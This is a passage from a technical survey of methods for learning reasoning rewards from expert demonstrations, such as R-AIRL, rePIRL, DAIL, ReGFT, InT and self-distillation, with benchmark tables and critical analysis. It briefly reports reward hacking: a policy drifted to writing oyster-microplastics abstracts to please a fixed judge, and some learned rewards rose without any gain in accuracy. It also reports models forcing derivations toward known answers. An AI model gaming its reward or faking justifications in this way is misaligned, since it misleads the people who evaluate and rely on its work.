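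In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found a clearer failure with human-written demonstrations. They used 22,000 faulty Python programs, each with a fix written by a person. A model trained with only the critic's score as its reward learned to make small edits like a human programmer's, but its fixes were no more likely to work. They point out that a critic that had learned correctness would have worked as a verifier. When they multiplied the critic's score by the unit test result, the share of working fixes rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small.

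The critic in this experiment began as a copy of the 7-billion-parameter policy. Bou and colleagues' results suggest that a larger critic might have done better, but no one has tried a much larger one on human-written fixes. Multiplying by test results is a good remedy where tests exist, but developers want a learned reward for problems that don't have tests.

Keeping the critic fixed does not solve the problem either. Bou and colleagues also trained a policy to write paper abstracts for a fixed judge, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had told to expect biomedical work. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end, 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters.

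Sun and van der Schaar instead fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then train the critic to tell the fine-tuned model's text from the original model's. Both sets of text come from versions of the same model, so quirks that only the expert has can't dominate the comparison. In their tests on helpful and harmless conversation, where GPT-4 had written the demonstrations, this critic chose better responses than critics trained on the demonstrations themselves.

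The idea has two weaknesses when applied to human reasoning traces. SFT copies habits as well as skills, so if the fine-tuned model had picked up the notation habit, the critic would learn to reward it too. The comparisons of training data also showed that SFT on human solutions often makes models worse at solving problems, or at least no better. When it makes them worse, the critic would learn to prefer the weaker model's work.

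### How R-AIRL labels its traces

Fanconi and colleagues call their method Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (R-AIRL). They expected a plain contest between expert and policy to teach the critic style, so they changed the labels. One round of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes eight traces for each of a batch of problems. Each problem also comes with an expert trace.
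2. The software sorts the traces into two sets. The positive set contains the expert traces and every policy trace whose final answer matches the expert's. The negative set contains the policy traces with a different answer, together with corrupted copies of expert traces.
3. The critic trains to tell the sets apart. It is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number per token, so it can score a trace at any point.
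4. The policy trains with GRPO on its own traces. The reward for a trace is the average of the critic's log-odds over its tokens, with extreme values cut off.

For GSM8K, a program creates the corruptions by flipping operators such as plus and minus, changing numbers slightly, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For multiple-choice questions, ChatGPT writes a plausible argument for each wrong option.

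The invented example shows why these labels should work. If the positive and negative sets are each half expert text and half policy text, the notation habit appears in 20.5% of both and adds nothing to the reward. This result depends on both additions. Without the corrupted expert traces, the habit would appear in 20.5% of the positive set and 1% of the negative set, and would still add 3.02. If the policy never matched the expert's answer, the positive set would be pure expert text, and the habit would add 0.67 even with the corruptions. The method is therefore most likely to reward style on the hardest problems, where the policy is least likely to match the expert's answer and an expert's help would be most useful.

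Fanconi and colleagues tried three scoring densities. A sparse critic scores only the last token, an interval critic scores every fifteenth token, and a dense critic scores every token. Unscored tokens take the score of the next scored token.

Every token of a trace carries the label of the whole trace, so a critic's dense score partway through can at best estimate how often traces that begin this way end up in the positive set. For the policy's own traces, that is a forecast of whether the answer will match the expert's. A step gets a low score if it makes a match less likely, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the step is justified.

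### What answer agreement and corruption each contribute

The most informative experiment in the paper adds these labels one at a time. Fanconi and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with an interval critic on GSM8K, the only one of their three question sets with human demonstrations. Each row below keeps the additions from the rows above it. The third column gives the gain in percentage points from letting the critic choose among several answers, and the last gives the chance that a correct trace outscores a wrong one.

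| Labels | Pass@1 after training | Gain from choosing | Correct beats wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer agreement | 31% | +4 | 62% |
| Answer agreement | 56% | +8 | 77% |
| Changed numbers | 58% | +10 | 78% |
| Swapped numbers | 56% | +15 | 84% |
| Flipped operators | 56% | +18 | 85% |

The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 without answer agreement to 0.47 with it, and to 0.54 with all the corruptions. Its correlation with format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 once the corruptions were added. A critic for human traces evidently learns style if nothing prevents it, and these labels are effective at preventing this.

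Of the two remedies, answer agreement added 25 points to the policy's accuracy, and the corruptions added at most two. The corruptions mainly improved the critic's ability to rank finished traces.

This makes it hard to attribute the result to the expert's reasoning. In GSM8K, the expert's final answer is also the one in the answer key, so a program that checks whether another answer matches it is effectively a verifier, although Fanconi and colleagues describe answer agreement as "weak, verifier-free supervision". Essays and legal briefs have no final answer to compare, so answer agreement, the remedy that contributed most to the result, can't be used for them.

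### Results against imitation and a real outcome reward

The main comparison covers three policies and three sets of questions. MMLU-Pro has exam questions from many subjects, with up to ten options each, and MedReason has questions from medical exams. The last column shows how the same policies performed with a true outcome reward.

| Questions | Policy | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome reward |
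|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 87.8% | 89.6% | 91.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 48.5% | 50.6% | 43.8% | 53.5% |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2% | 43.3% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 48.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9% | 55.6% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 57.1% |
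| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4% | 67.1% | 66.3% | 67.6% | 69.2% |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5% | 77.6% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 82.8% |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% |

Fanconi and colleagues report that R-AIRL beats SFT in seven of the nine cases if one picks the best density for each case. The sparse critic alone also beats SFT in seven. The gains on GSM8K are about 14 to 16 points, while the others are under three points and have overlapping confidence intervals.

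Human GSM8K solutions were also poor training text for two of Chandra and colleagues' three student models, so the large gain may be partly due to the weakness of SFT on human text. The other six comparisons provide little evidence about learning from people because they use model-written demonstrations.

SFT is arguably the wrong baseline for R-AIRL, because it never compares the policy's answers with the expert's, while R-AIRL does so at every step. The true outcome reward uses much the same information about answers but ignores the expert's steps, and it beat every version of R-AIRL in all nine cases. The margin was only one to three points on GSM8K, so the critic lost little of the information in the answers. These figures show no sign that the critic gained anything from the expert's steps.

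Dense scoring was the least reliable. With it, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 86% with sparse scoring. Fanconi and colleagues saw runs where the learned reward kept rising but accuracy didn't, which they attribute to the critic misjudging individual tokens. The labels probably make such errors likely. If a program changes one number near the end of an expert trace, all the sound steps before it get a negative label, although the same steps have a positive label in the original.

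### Choosing among answers and finding errors

A critic can still be useful if it works on problems without known answers. Fanconi and colleagues had each trained policy write 16 traces per problem and used the critic to choose one. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for the policy that dense training had reduced to 38%, so it recovered only part of the loss. Most gains were between one and six points.

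A majority vote needs no critic, and with many samples it often does better than the critic. When Qwen2.5-7B answered GSM8K questions after supervised fine-tuning, the sparse critic added 6.0 points with two samples, too few for a vote to help much. With 16 samples, the critic added 11.3 points, the vote added 15.6, and a vote weighted by the critic's scores added 16.4.

Critics also carried over to other subjects. One trained on MMLU-Pro with Llama3.1-8B improved the choice of GSM8K answers by 7.7 points, compared with 12.1 for a critic trained on GSM8K itself. Some of what the critics learn must therefore be general signs that a trace is going well, rather than anything specific to how the experts did arithmetic. (The medical critics' gains on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro equal those of the home-trained critics to the decimal in all four cases, which looks like a copying error.)

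To test whether the critic can find mistakes, Fanconi and colleagues took correct GSM8K traces, changed one operator or number in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With an interval critic, the drop fell within seven tokens of the change in 86.1% of traces. This is their headline figure, but the interval critic's scores are so coarse that chance alone would give 56%. The dense critic's result is more impressive because, with the same Llama3.1-8B backbone, the drop fell within one token of the change in 65.8% of traces, while chance would give about 12%.

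However, the critic had trained on the same kinds of change, so this result is weak evidence that it can catch other mistakes. For mistakes that a model makes by itself, the paper gives only individual examples. In one, the reward drops at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is right, so the mistake must be in how it is applied to the problem. A critic that could catch such mistakes regularly would be valuable. How well the reward locates a mistake also depends on how it divides credit among steps, which demonstrations don't determine, as the last section explained.

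### rePIRL

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *rePIRL*, also learn a process reward from expert traces, but their expert is a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. The method's objective comes from maximum-entropy IRL. For a trace τ with learned reward r(τ), it is

$$\max_{r}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \text{expert}}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{e^{r(\tau)}}{\pi(\tau)}\right]$$

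The second term estimates the sum of $e^{r}$ over all possible traces, the Z of the taxi-driver model, from the few traces the policy writes. Dividing by π(τ) corrects for the policy writing some traces more often than others. Wu and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to training an expert-versus-policy critic whose formula already includes the policy's probability. That leaves r to learn $\log p_E$ plus a constant, which again rewards writing what the expert tends to write.

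The working algorithm differs from this because it uses a verifier to check the policy's attempts. Correct attempts join Claude's traces as positive examples, much as in R-AIRL, and only failed attempts serve as negative examples. The policy's reward comes mostly from the verifier, with the learned reward added at a weight of 0.05 or 0.1. The main experiments therefore need a verifier throughout, although the paper's title describes a reward learned through inverse reinforcement learning.

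Dividing by π(τ) may also make nearly all of the contrast come from the least probable failure in a batch, which will often just be the longest. If two failed attempts have log-probabilities of −300 and −310, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first.

The table gives average scores on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks, with one answer per problem.

| Policy and subject | Untrained | SFT on Claude's traces | Outcome reward | SFT, then outcome reward | rePIRL |
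|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 28.4% | 20.6% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 22.5% | 21.4% | 24.1% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 30.5% | 25.7% | 38.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 34.0% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% | 39.8% |

Unlike R-AIRL, rePIRL beats a plain outcome reward, but its advantage in mathematics is fragile. For Qwen2.5-3B the advantage is 1.8 points, and 1.3 of those come from two extra correct answers on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled answers per problem, the advantage fell to 0.7 points for Qwen2.5-3B and 1.2 for Qwen3-4B. They didn't repeat this check for programming, where the gains are larger.

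In an ablation, the gain disappeared when Wu and colleagues stopped adding the policy's own correct attempts to the positive set and used only Claude's traces. The mathematics average for Qwen2.5-3B fell to 31.7%, the same as with the outcome reward alone. Replacing Claude with DeepSeek-R1 as the expert made little difference.

The learned reward does contain information about correctness. Wu and colleagues froze a trained critic and used it to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on other mathematics problems. They used no verifier, and the only other reward signal was a penalty for badly formatted answers. The new policy did about as well as one trained with a verifier. A developer could therefore train a critic on problems with checkable answers and use it on problems without them, provided the two kinds of problem are similar enough. Both sets of problems in this test were competition mathematics,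 and nobody has shown that such a critic would carry over to legal argument.

### Whether the expert's steps add anything beyond the answer

Both papers give the critic the expert's steps and information about which answers are right, but neither tests the answer information alone, so neither isolates the effect of the steps. The closest results suggest that the steps may not help. R-AIRL never beat the outcome reward, and rePIRL did no better than the outcome reward in mathematics when Claude's traces were its only positive examples. The best evidence that the steps do help is that corrupted expert traces improved ranking. But a program could corrupt the policy's own correct traces just as easily, and that might improve ranking by the same amount.

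An easy experiment, still missing, would be to run R-AIRL on GSM8K with the expert's answers but not the expert's steps. The positive set would then contain only the policy's traces that match those answers, and the corrupted traces would be made from them. If accuracy, ranking and error-finding all stayed the same, the human solutions would have contributed only their final answers. If they got worse, a second run could use the human solutions reworded by the policy, to separate the value of the steps from the effect of the wording. Cai and colleagues go further and leave out the expert's steps entirely, using a critic that compares only answers.

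## Rewriting expert solutions as the model's own reasoning

A developer can also show an expert's steps to the model being trained, rather than to a critic. Several methods give the model a problem and an expert's solution and have it write its own reasoning that follows the solution. The developer then removes the solution from the prompt and trains the model on the new text. This text should be closer to the model's usual writing than the expert's solution is, while still containing ideas that the model wouldn't have found alone. Chandra and colleagues' students improved when a model only paraphrased human solutions, but in these methods the model also has to supply the reasoning that the expert left out.

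### STaR: reasoning backwards from the answer

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) developed the basic technique for datasets that have answers but no reasoning. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a "rationale" and an answer for every training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model.

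The model learns nothing in this loop from questions it keeps answering wrongly. For those questions, the researchers marked the right answer in the prompt and asked for a rationale leading to it, a step they called rationalization. They then deleted the mark from the training data so the model would learn to produce the rationale without it.

The ordinary loop samples a rationale r from p(r | x), where x is the question, and rationalization samples it from p(r | x, y), where y is the right answer. Rationales sampled with y given reach the right answer more often, but the model can write them by finding any connection between the question and y.

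On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K it made almost no difference (accuracy was 10.1% without it and 10.7% with it), and it supplied rationales for only 0.5% of the training problems. Even with the answer in the prompt, GPT-J could rarely write arithmetic that led to it.

A poor rationale can more easily accompany a right answer on commonsense questions, since almost any plausible sentence can precede the marked option. Zelikman and colleagues found fallacies among the rationales that had right answers. Some made remarks about the topic that didn't support the answer, and others asserted that the question implied the answer without explaining why. Crowdworkers still preferred STaR's rationales to ones that people had written for the same questions. The researchers took this as a sign that good rationales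 are hard to get from people, not that GPT-J reasoned at a human level.

### How DAIL rewrites a solution

The answer alone gives a model little help with an olympiad problem. Distribution Aligned Imitation Learning (DAIL), the method of Mendes and colleagues, gives the model the expert's entire solution and asks it to write a fuller version. The method mainly aims to fill in didactic shortcuts, the steps that an author leaves to the reader. In one of their examples, a geometry proof relies on an angle being acute without showing why. A more ordinary example is a phrase like "solving with the quadratic formula, we obtain", followed by the roots without any working. SFT on such text trains a model to state results instead of deriving them.

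The same model serves as both student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher, a frozen copy, also gets the expert's solution. The teacher is instructed to write as if it were solving the problem for the first time, derive every intermediate result from scratch and never mention the solution. Sampling text from the teacher worked well for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers step by step but doesn't search at length. The rewritten solutions were about four times as long as the originals.

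Qwen3, which thinks at length before it answers, caused more trouble. Its rewritten solutions kept citing the reference and contained fewer self-corrections than its normal reasoning. Mendes and colleagues therefore had student and teacher write each trace together, one token at a time:

1. The student proposes a token.
2. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least τ, the token stays.
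3. Otherwise the teacher chooses the token.

They set τ to 0.8 and describe the student as deferring to the teacher only when necessary, but the student's role seems smaller than that. The teacher can't give two tokens a probability of 0.8 each, so the only token that can pass is one the teacher already rates as highly likely. When no token is that likely, the teacher always chooses.

Suppose the teacher gives "Therefore" a probability of 0.85 and gives 0.15 to a word that begins a citation of the reference solution. The student, which has no solution to cite, gives "Therefore" 0.99. The citation now appears only if the student proposes something else (1%) and the teacher then picks the citation (15%), so its probability falls from 15% to 0.15%. But the same rule also makes a self-correction rarer if the teacher gives it a low probability, even if it would be natural for the student. Mixed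 writing gave better results than the teacher alone for Qwen3-8B and slightly worse ones for Qwen2.5. The improvement probably comes from removing the citations, although Mendes and colleagues suggest that it comes from preserving the student's natural way of reasoning.

### Rationalization shortcuts and the contrastive loss

Filling the gaps creates a new problem because a teacher given the solution has each intermediate result before deriving it and can force a derivation to come out right. In one rewritten solution, the model obtained an expression with an irrational part, ignored that part, and carried on with the number it needed. Mendes and colleagues call such a weak or missing justification a rationalization shortcut. Unlike a didactic shortcut, which leaves out an argument that exists, it hides the fact that the model never found one.

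To discourage these, they bring in a third copy of the model, the "negative reference". A simple program extracts the numbers and short expressions from the expert's solution, and the negative reference sees this list and, where there is one, the final answer, but none of the argument. It should therefore tend to jump from one known result to the next. Training minimizes the following quantity, added up over the tokens of the rewritten trace:

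$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})\;-\;\gamma\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{negative reference})$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions over the next token are. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference. With a little algebra one can find the distribution that minimizes the total. If the teacher gives a token probability $q_T$ and the negative reference gives it $q_N$, the student's ideal probability is proportional to

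$$q_T^{\,1/(1-\gamma)}\; q_N^{\,-\gamma/(1-\gamma)}$$

Suppose only two continuations are possible, a careful derivation and a jump to the known result. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the negative reference gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 0.1, the value Mendes and colleagues chose, the target becomes about 0.65 and 0.35. The correction is small, so the target will still favor a shortcut that the teacher strongly prefers.

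### What DAIL gained

For the first experiment, Mendes and colleagues kept the 417 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts. When the community wiki had several solutions to a problem, the teacher received all of them. The table compares DAIL with GRPO on the same 417 problems and on a separate set of more than 40,000. All three benchmarks consist of competition mathematics.

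| Training | IMO-AnswerBench, pass@1 / pass@128 | BeyondAIME, pass@1 / pass@128 | AIME 2024–25, pass@1 / pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% / 33.5% | 4.1% / 41.0% | 9.8% / 51.7% |
| GRPO, same problems | 7.7% / 32.8% | 4.2% / 40.0% | 9.0% / 53.3% |
| GRPO, 40,000 problems | 7.7% / 27.8% | 4.9% / 27.0% | 12.0% / 41.7% |
| DAIL | 6.4% / 37.8% | 4.3% / 46.0% | 8.8% / 63.3% |

DAIL raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts by 4 to 12 percentage points, but it didn't make the model more likely to be right on a single attempt. That gain is useful before reinforcement learning, but much less so for a developer without a verifier, who would have to pick out a correct answer from the 128.

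SFT on the wiki solutions made the model worse. The model still had some of the highest scores on the training problems, which suggests that it had memorized them. STaR's rationalization, which gives the model only the final answer as a hint, also made it worse.

The experiments with critics left open whether an expert's steps add anything beyond the answer. STaR's failure suggests that they do at this level of difficulty. But the two methods also differed in their loss, since the STaR baseline used ordinary SFT and DAIL used the contrastive loss. Mendes and colleagues report that ordinary SFT on DAIL's own rewritten traces also hurt performance on new problems, so the loss may account for part of STaR's deficit.

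On BeyondAIME, pass@128 was 41% for the untrained model, 44% after training only to match the teacher, and 46% with the full loss, which adds a contrastive term. Training the student to imitate the negative reference lowered pass@128 to 38.1%. The benchmark has 100 problems, so the contrastive term raised the number solved by two. Most of the gain came from matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which convey more about the expert's solution than a single written trace can.

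The second experiment trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 669 olympiad proofs by Evan Chen, for problems that no answer key could have scored. Mendes and colleagues then cut off the models' thinking at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens and measured pass@128. The trained models needed only half as many tokens to do about as well as the original models. The researchers think the models picked up the directness of expert proofs.

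However, long traces were expensive to generate, so they had also cut off the rewritten proofs after 256 tokens, which is enough for the plan of an argument and perhaps its first step. Although the teacher had Chen's whole proof in its prompt, the students trained mostly on the openings of proofs. Better openings would help most when a model has to keep its reasoning short, and the gains were indeed largest on hard benchmarks with tight length limits.

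DAIL also failed to improve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is weaker at mathematics, when trained on the 417 AIME solutions. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare questions that a language model grades against written criteria, Qwen2.5's total score was 0.16 before and after training, although the teacher had seen both an expert answer and the marking criteria for each of the 1,529 training questions. Of the experiments, this is the closest to professional work without a verifier.

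### Solutions as hints

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) uses human solutions only to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Its method, ReGFT, shows Qwen3-4B-Instruct the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution and asks it to solve the problem from the beginning. The remaining 20% usually contains the final answer, so the model has to find the answer itself. The model then trains on the attempts that an answer checker marks correct, together with correct attempts it made without help.

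Showing the model most of a correct solution helped less than one might expect. With 64 attempts at each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, the model solved 68.6% unaided and 70.8% with this hint. The hint made 5.9% of the problems newly solvable, but another 3.6% were solvable only without it. Wu and colleagues attribute the low ceiling to the model not always understanding the human argument and to the checker rejecting some sound answers, particularly to proof-style questions.

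| Preparation | AIME 2024, before / after RL | AIME 2025, before / after RL | BeyondAIME, before / after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% / 67.1% | 46.7% / 60.5% | 30.5% / 39.8% |
| Own correct attempts | 62.1% / 68.3% | 46.8% / 60.8% | 31.3% / 38.3% |
| Own and guided attempts (ReGFT) | 60.0% / 70.0% | 47.8% / 61.6% | 31.3% / 40.3% |

Adding the guided attempts raised the final scores by one or two points over training on the model's own attempts alone. Training on the raw human solutions instead gave substantially lower scores both before and after reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning could have moved the model back towards its own way of writing.

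### Solutions as a way to find the first mistake

The model can also use an expert solution to correct its own work. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced intervention training, in which the model compares its failed attempt at a problem with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step, and writes one replacement step. Most of the resulting trace is the model's own reasoning, and the expert solution influences only the correction, which is usually under 200 tokens long.

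To test the corrections, Yang and colleagues took 334 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct hadn't solved in 128 attempts. They had the model continue 32 times from various starting points, without showing it the reference.

| Where the model continues from | Problems solved at least once | Share of correct attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| Just before the supposed mistake | 31 | 0.07% |
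| Just after the supposed mistake | 29 | 0.07% |
| A correction written without the reference | 47 | 0.17% |
| A correction written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |

The reference made the corrections about nine times as effective. It is less certain that the model had found the real mistake. Continuing from just before the supposed error worked no better than keeping the error, perhaps because the model made the same mistake again. The improvement came from the content of the new step, which may have included an idea from the reference that would have helped at many points in the attempt. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that gave away the final answer, but an intermediate result can be nearly as helpful.

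They trained only on corrections that led to at least one correct answer, so this stage needs an answer key. The model trained on its own steps up to the mistake plus the correction, but not on the rest of the solution. When they included the rest, it solved far fewer problems. The next table gives results after reinforcement learning, except in its first row. Scores are pass@1 for the first two benchmarks and pass@8 for the other two.

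| Preparation | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no reinforcement learning | 11.7% | 41.6% | 26.2% | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| None | 23.5% | 46.5% | 35.2% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| SFT on reference solutions | 11.6% | 27.5% | 25.2% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| SFT on the model's rewritten solutions | 15.5% | 38.7% | 36.7% | 23.9% | 28.7% |
| SFT on single corrections (InT) | 25.6% | 49.8% | 36.2% | 28.2% | 34.9% |

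Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage over plain reinforcement learning, 33.7% against 28.3%, but their average includes the training problems. On the four test sets alone, the advantage is three percentage points.

The model that started from reference solutions ended up below the untrained one, as the ReGFT result would suggest. The two experiments aren't fully independent, because they used the same base model and overlapping problems, and Gemini had written some of Yang and colleagues' references. More surprisingly, SFT on whole solutions that the model had rewritten while seeing the reference was also worse than no preparation. Mendes and colleagues found the same with ordinary SFT. Rewriting an expert's solution in the model's own words alone therefore isn't enough. The versions that worked changed one step at a time, kept only attempts that passed an answer checker, or replaced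 ordinary SFT with a different loss.

### A reward from reading the solution

Reading a solution changes the probability that a model gives to each possible next token, and a developer can use that change as a process reward without training a critic. Let y be a trace that the model wrote for problem x without help, and let s be the expert's solution. The software computes the probability of every token in y twice, with and without s in the prompt. The score of the t-th token is

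$$r_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, s, y_1 \dots y_{t-1}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1 \dots y_{t-1})$$

Over the whole trace, these scores add up to log p(y | x, s) − log p(y | x).

The Game of 24 puzzle from earlier gives a small example. The numbers are 4, 9, 10 and 13, and the expert's solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Treat each operation as one token and suppose that the model writes "10 − 4" and then "13 + 9", with these invented probabilities:

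| Token | Without the solution | With the solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 − 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 | ln 6 = +1.79 |
| 13 + 9 | 0.40 | 0.05 | ln 0.125 = −2.08 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.03 | ln 0.75 = −0.29 |

An outcome reward would give this failed attempt a single low score. Here the first step gets credit and the second gets the blame.

The same method also penalizes reasonable exploration, because the score measures agreement with one particular solution, whether or not a step is justified. If the model opens with 4 × 9, as the player in the earlier transcript did, reading the solution might lower that token's probability from 0.30 to 0.03, for a score of −2.30, even though 36 is a reasonable number to try before knowing the solution. A sound argument by a different route would also score badly wherever the expert's solution makes that route less likely.

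Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, derive this score as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They start from an update that raises the reward r but pays a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the current policy $\pi_k$. The best new policy is then proportional to $\pi_k(y \mid x)\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y, x) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_k(y \mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

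where $\pi^*$ is that best policy. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so they assume that the model behaves approximately like it when an expert demonstration is in the prompt. Substituting that model for $\pi^*$, and dropping β and the constant, gives the score above.

The claim about what the expert wants depends entirely on the assumption, because everything before it is standard mathematics. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on a task that requires choosing the right software tool call. The model got 42% right without demonstrations and 100% with them, and the researchers judged the reasoning valid in all 50 traces they read. With demonstrations, the model also stayed closer to its usual behaviour than a model trained on them with SFT. But each demonstration contained the right call, so the perfect score shows only that the model could use it. Choosing a tool also leaves far less room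 for forced derivations than writing an olympiad proof does.

By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent, the score of a whole trace would equal log p(s | x, y) − log p(s | x), which measures how much the trace helps predict the expert's solution. A real language model is only roughly consistent in this way. Under perfect consistency, each token's score would be the change in log p(s | x, text so far), which has the form of the potential differences that Ng and colleagues studied. The token scores add up to something informative here because this potential isn't zero at the end of a trace. The trace that best predicts an expert's solution will contain its ideas, but it may also repeat its notation and omissions.

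This reward also has two practical limits. It needs an expert solution to every problem it scores, so a developer can't use it, unlike Fanconi and colleagues' trained critic, to choose among answers to a new question. And if the reward always compares against the current policy, its scores approach zero as the policy learns to behave like the teacher, much as a perfect critic's scores do.

### Self-distillation in practice

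Self-distillation trains a model to match its own behaviour when given extra information in the prompt. In Shenfeld and colleagues' version, the student writes the answers, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the teacher, which sees the demonstration. Their derivation requires one direction of the KL divergence, but the opposite direction worked better in practice, so the algorithm they ran doesn't exactly maximize the reward they derived.

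Self-distillation can still work well when the demonstrations contain no reasoning. When Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length, was trained on medical questions with answers only, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by nearly a third. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and mostly preserved response length. On science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters but seven points better at 14 billion. Its advantage grew with model size because larger models make better use of a demonstration in the prompt.

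Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use the same log-ratio where GRPO uses an attempt's score relative to the group. Their method, SDPO, therefore gives each possible next token its own credit. The extra information is an error message from a program or a successful attempt by the model itself, rather than an expert's solution. In one example, the model writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n and gets the feedback "Don't include n." The scores of its original answer are near zero except at the few tokens responsible for the mistake.

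With error messages as feedback, SDPO reached 48.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. These results show that the signal can locate mistakes, but not that it can extract an expert's reasoning. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes the objective more generally, with a verified reasoning trace or a known answer as the extra information, so the objective would also cover an expert's solution.

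This signal assigns credit poorly over time. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that SDPO scores each token only by the immediate difference between teacher and student, not by its later effects. An early choice on which the two agree is therefore not penalized, even if it causes an error ten lines later. Proofs contain many such choices. The paper proves that this kind of training can converge to a suboptimal policy even in a two-step problem. Mendes and colleagues tried a similar version of DAIL in which the student writes the training text, and found that it learned extremely slowly on their hard problems.

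DAIL's negative reference suggests a better baseline for the reward. Comparing a model that has seen the solution with one that has seen nothing mixes the effect of the argument with the effect of knowing the results. A developer could instead compare it with a model that has seen only the results. With invented probabilities, the difference looks like this:

| Token | Seen nothing | Seen results only | Seen full solution | Score against nothing | Score against results only |
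|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number from the solution | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +2.48 | +0.18 |
| The key idea of the argument | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.50 | +2.30 | +2.12 |

The usual baseline rewards both tokens about equally, while the second mostly rewards the idea. DAIL uses a weak version of this contrast in its loss, but none of these experiments uses it as a reward. Such a reward would directly measure how much an expert's steps contribute beyond the answer.

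### Rewriting reasoning around fixed actions and answers

Developers can keep an expert's decisions and discard the reasoning. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, did this for agents that operate websites. Qwen3-8B was given the goal, the page and the recorded action, such as a click, and wrote its own reason for the action. On the benchmark WebArena-Lite, the trained agent completed 21.2% of the tasks with self-written reasons and 17.0% with the original ones, which barely improved on the untrained model's 16.4%. Another model had written the original reasons, so the experiment is evidence about a mismatch between models, not about human experts.

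*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) trains a separate model, the generator, to write reasoning in the style of the student's model family. Given a conversation and its final answer, the generator reconstructs the missing reasoning. It is trained against a critic that learns to distinguish the family's real traces from generated ones. Wang used the generator to write new reasoning for 5,000 answers by Claude Fable 5, then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the result. The trained model scored 68.3% on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, compared with 64.6% and 52.4% when trained on Fable 5's own reasoning for the same answers.

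Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and the runs were unstable. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning fell to 33.5% on HumanEval+ partway through and then recovered, so a difference of four points could easily be chance. A second comparison, using answers from GPT-6.1-SOL, showed a much larger gap that is less likely to be chance. The student scored 59.2% on HumanEval+ with TraceForge's reasoning and 3.7% with reasoning from an earlier method of reconstructing traces. Training on reasoning reconstructed from an answer can evidently ruin a student's performance if that reasoning is poorly written.

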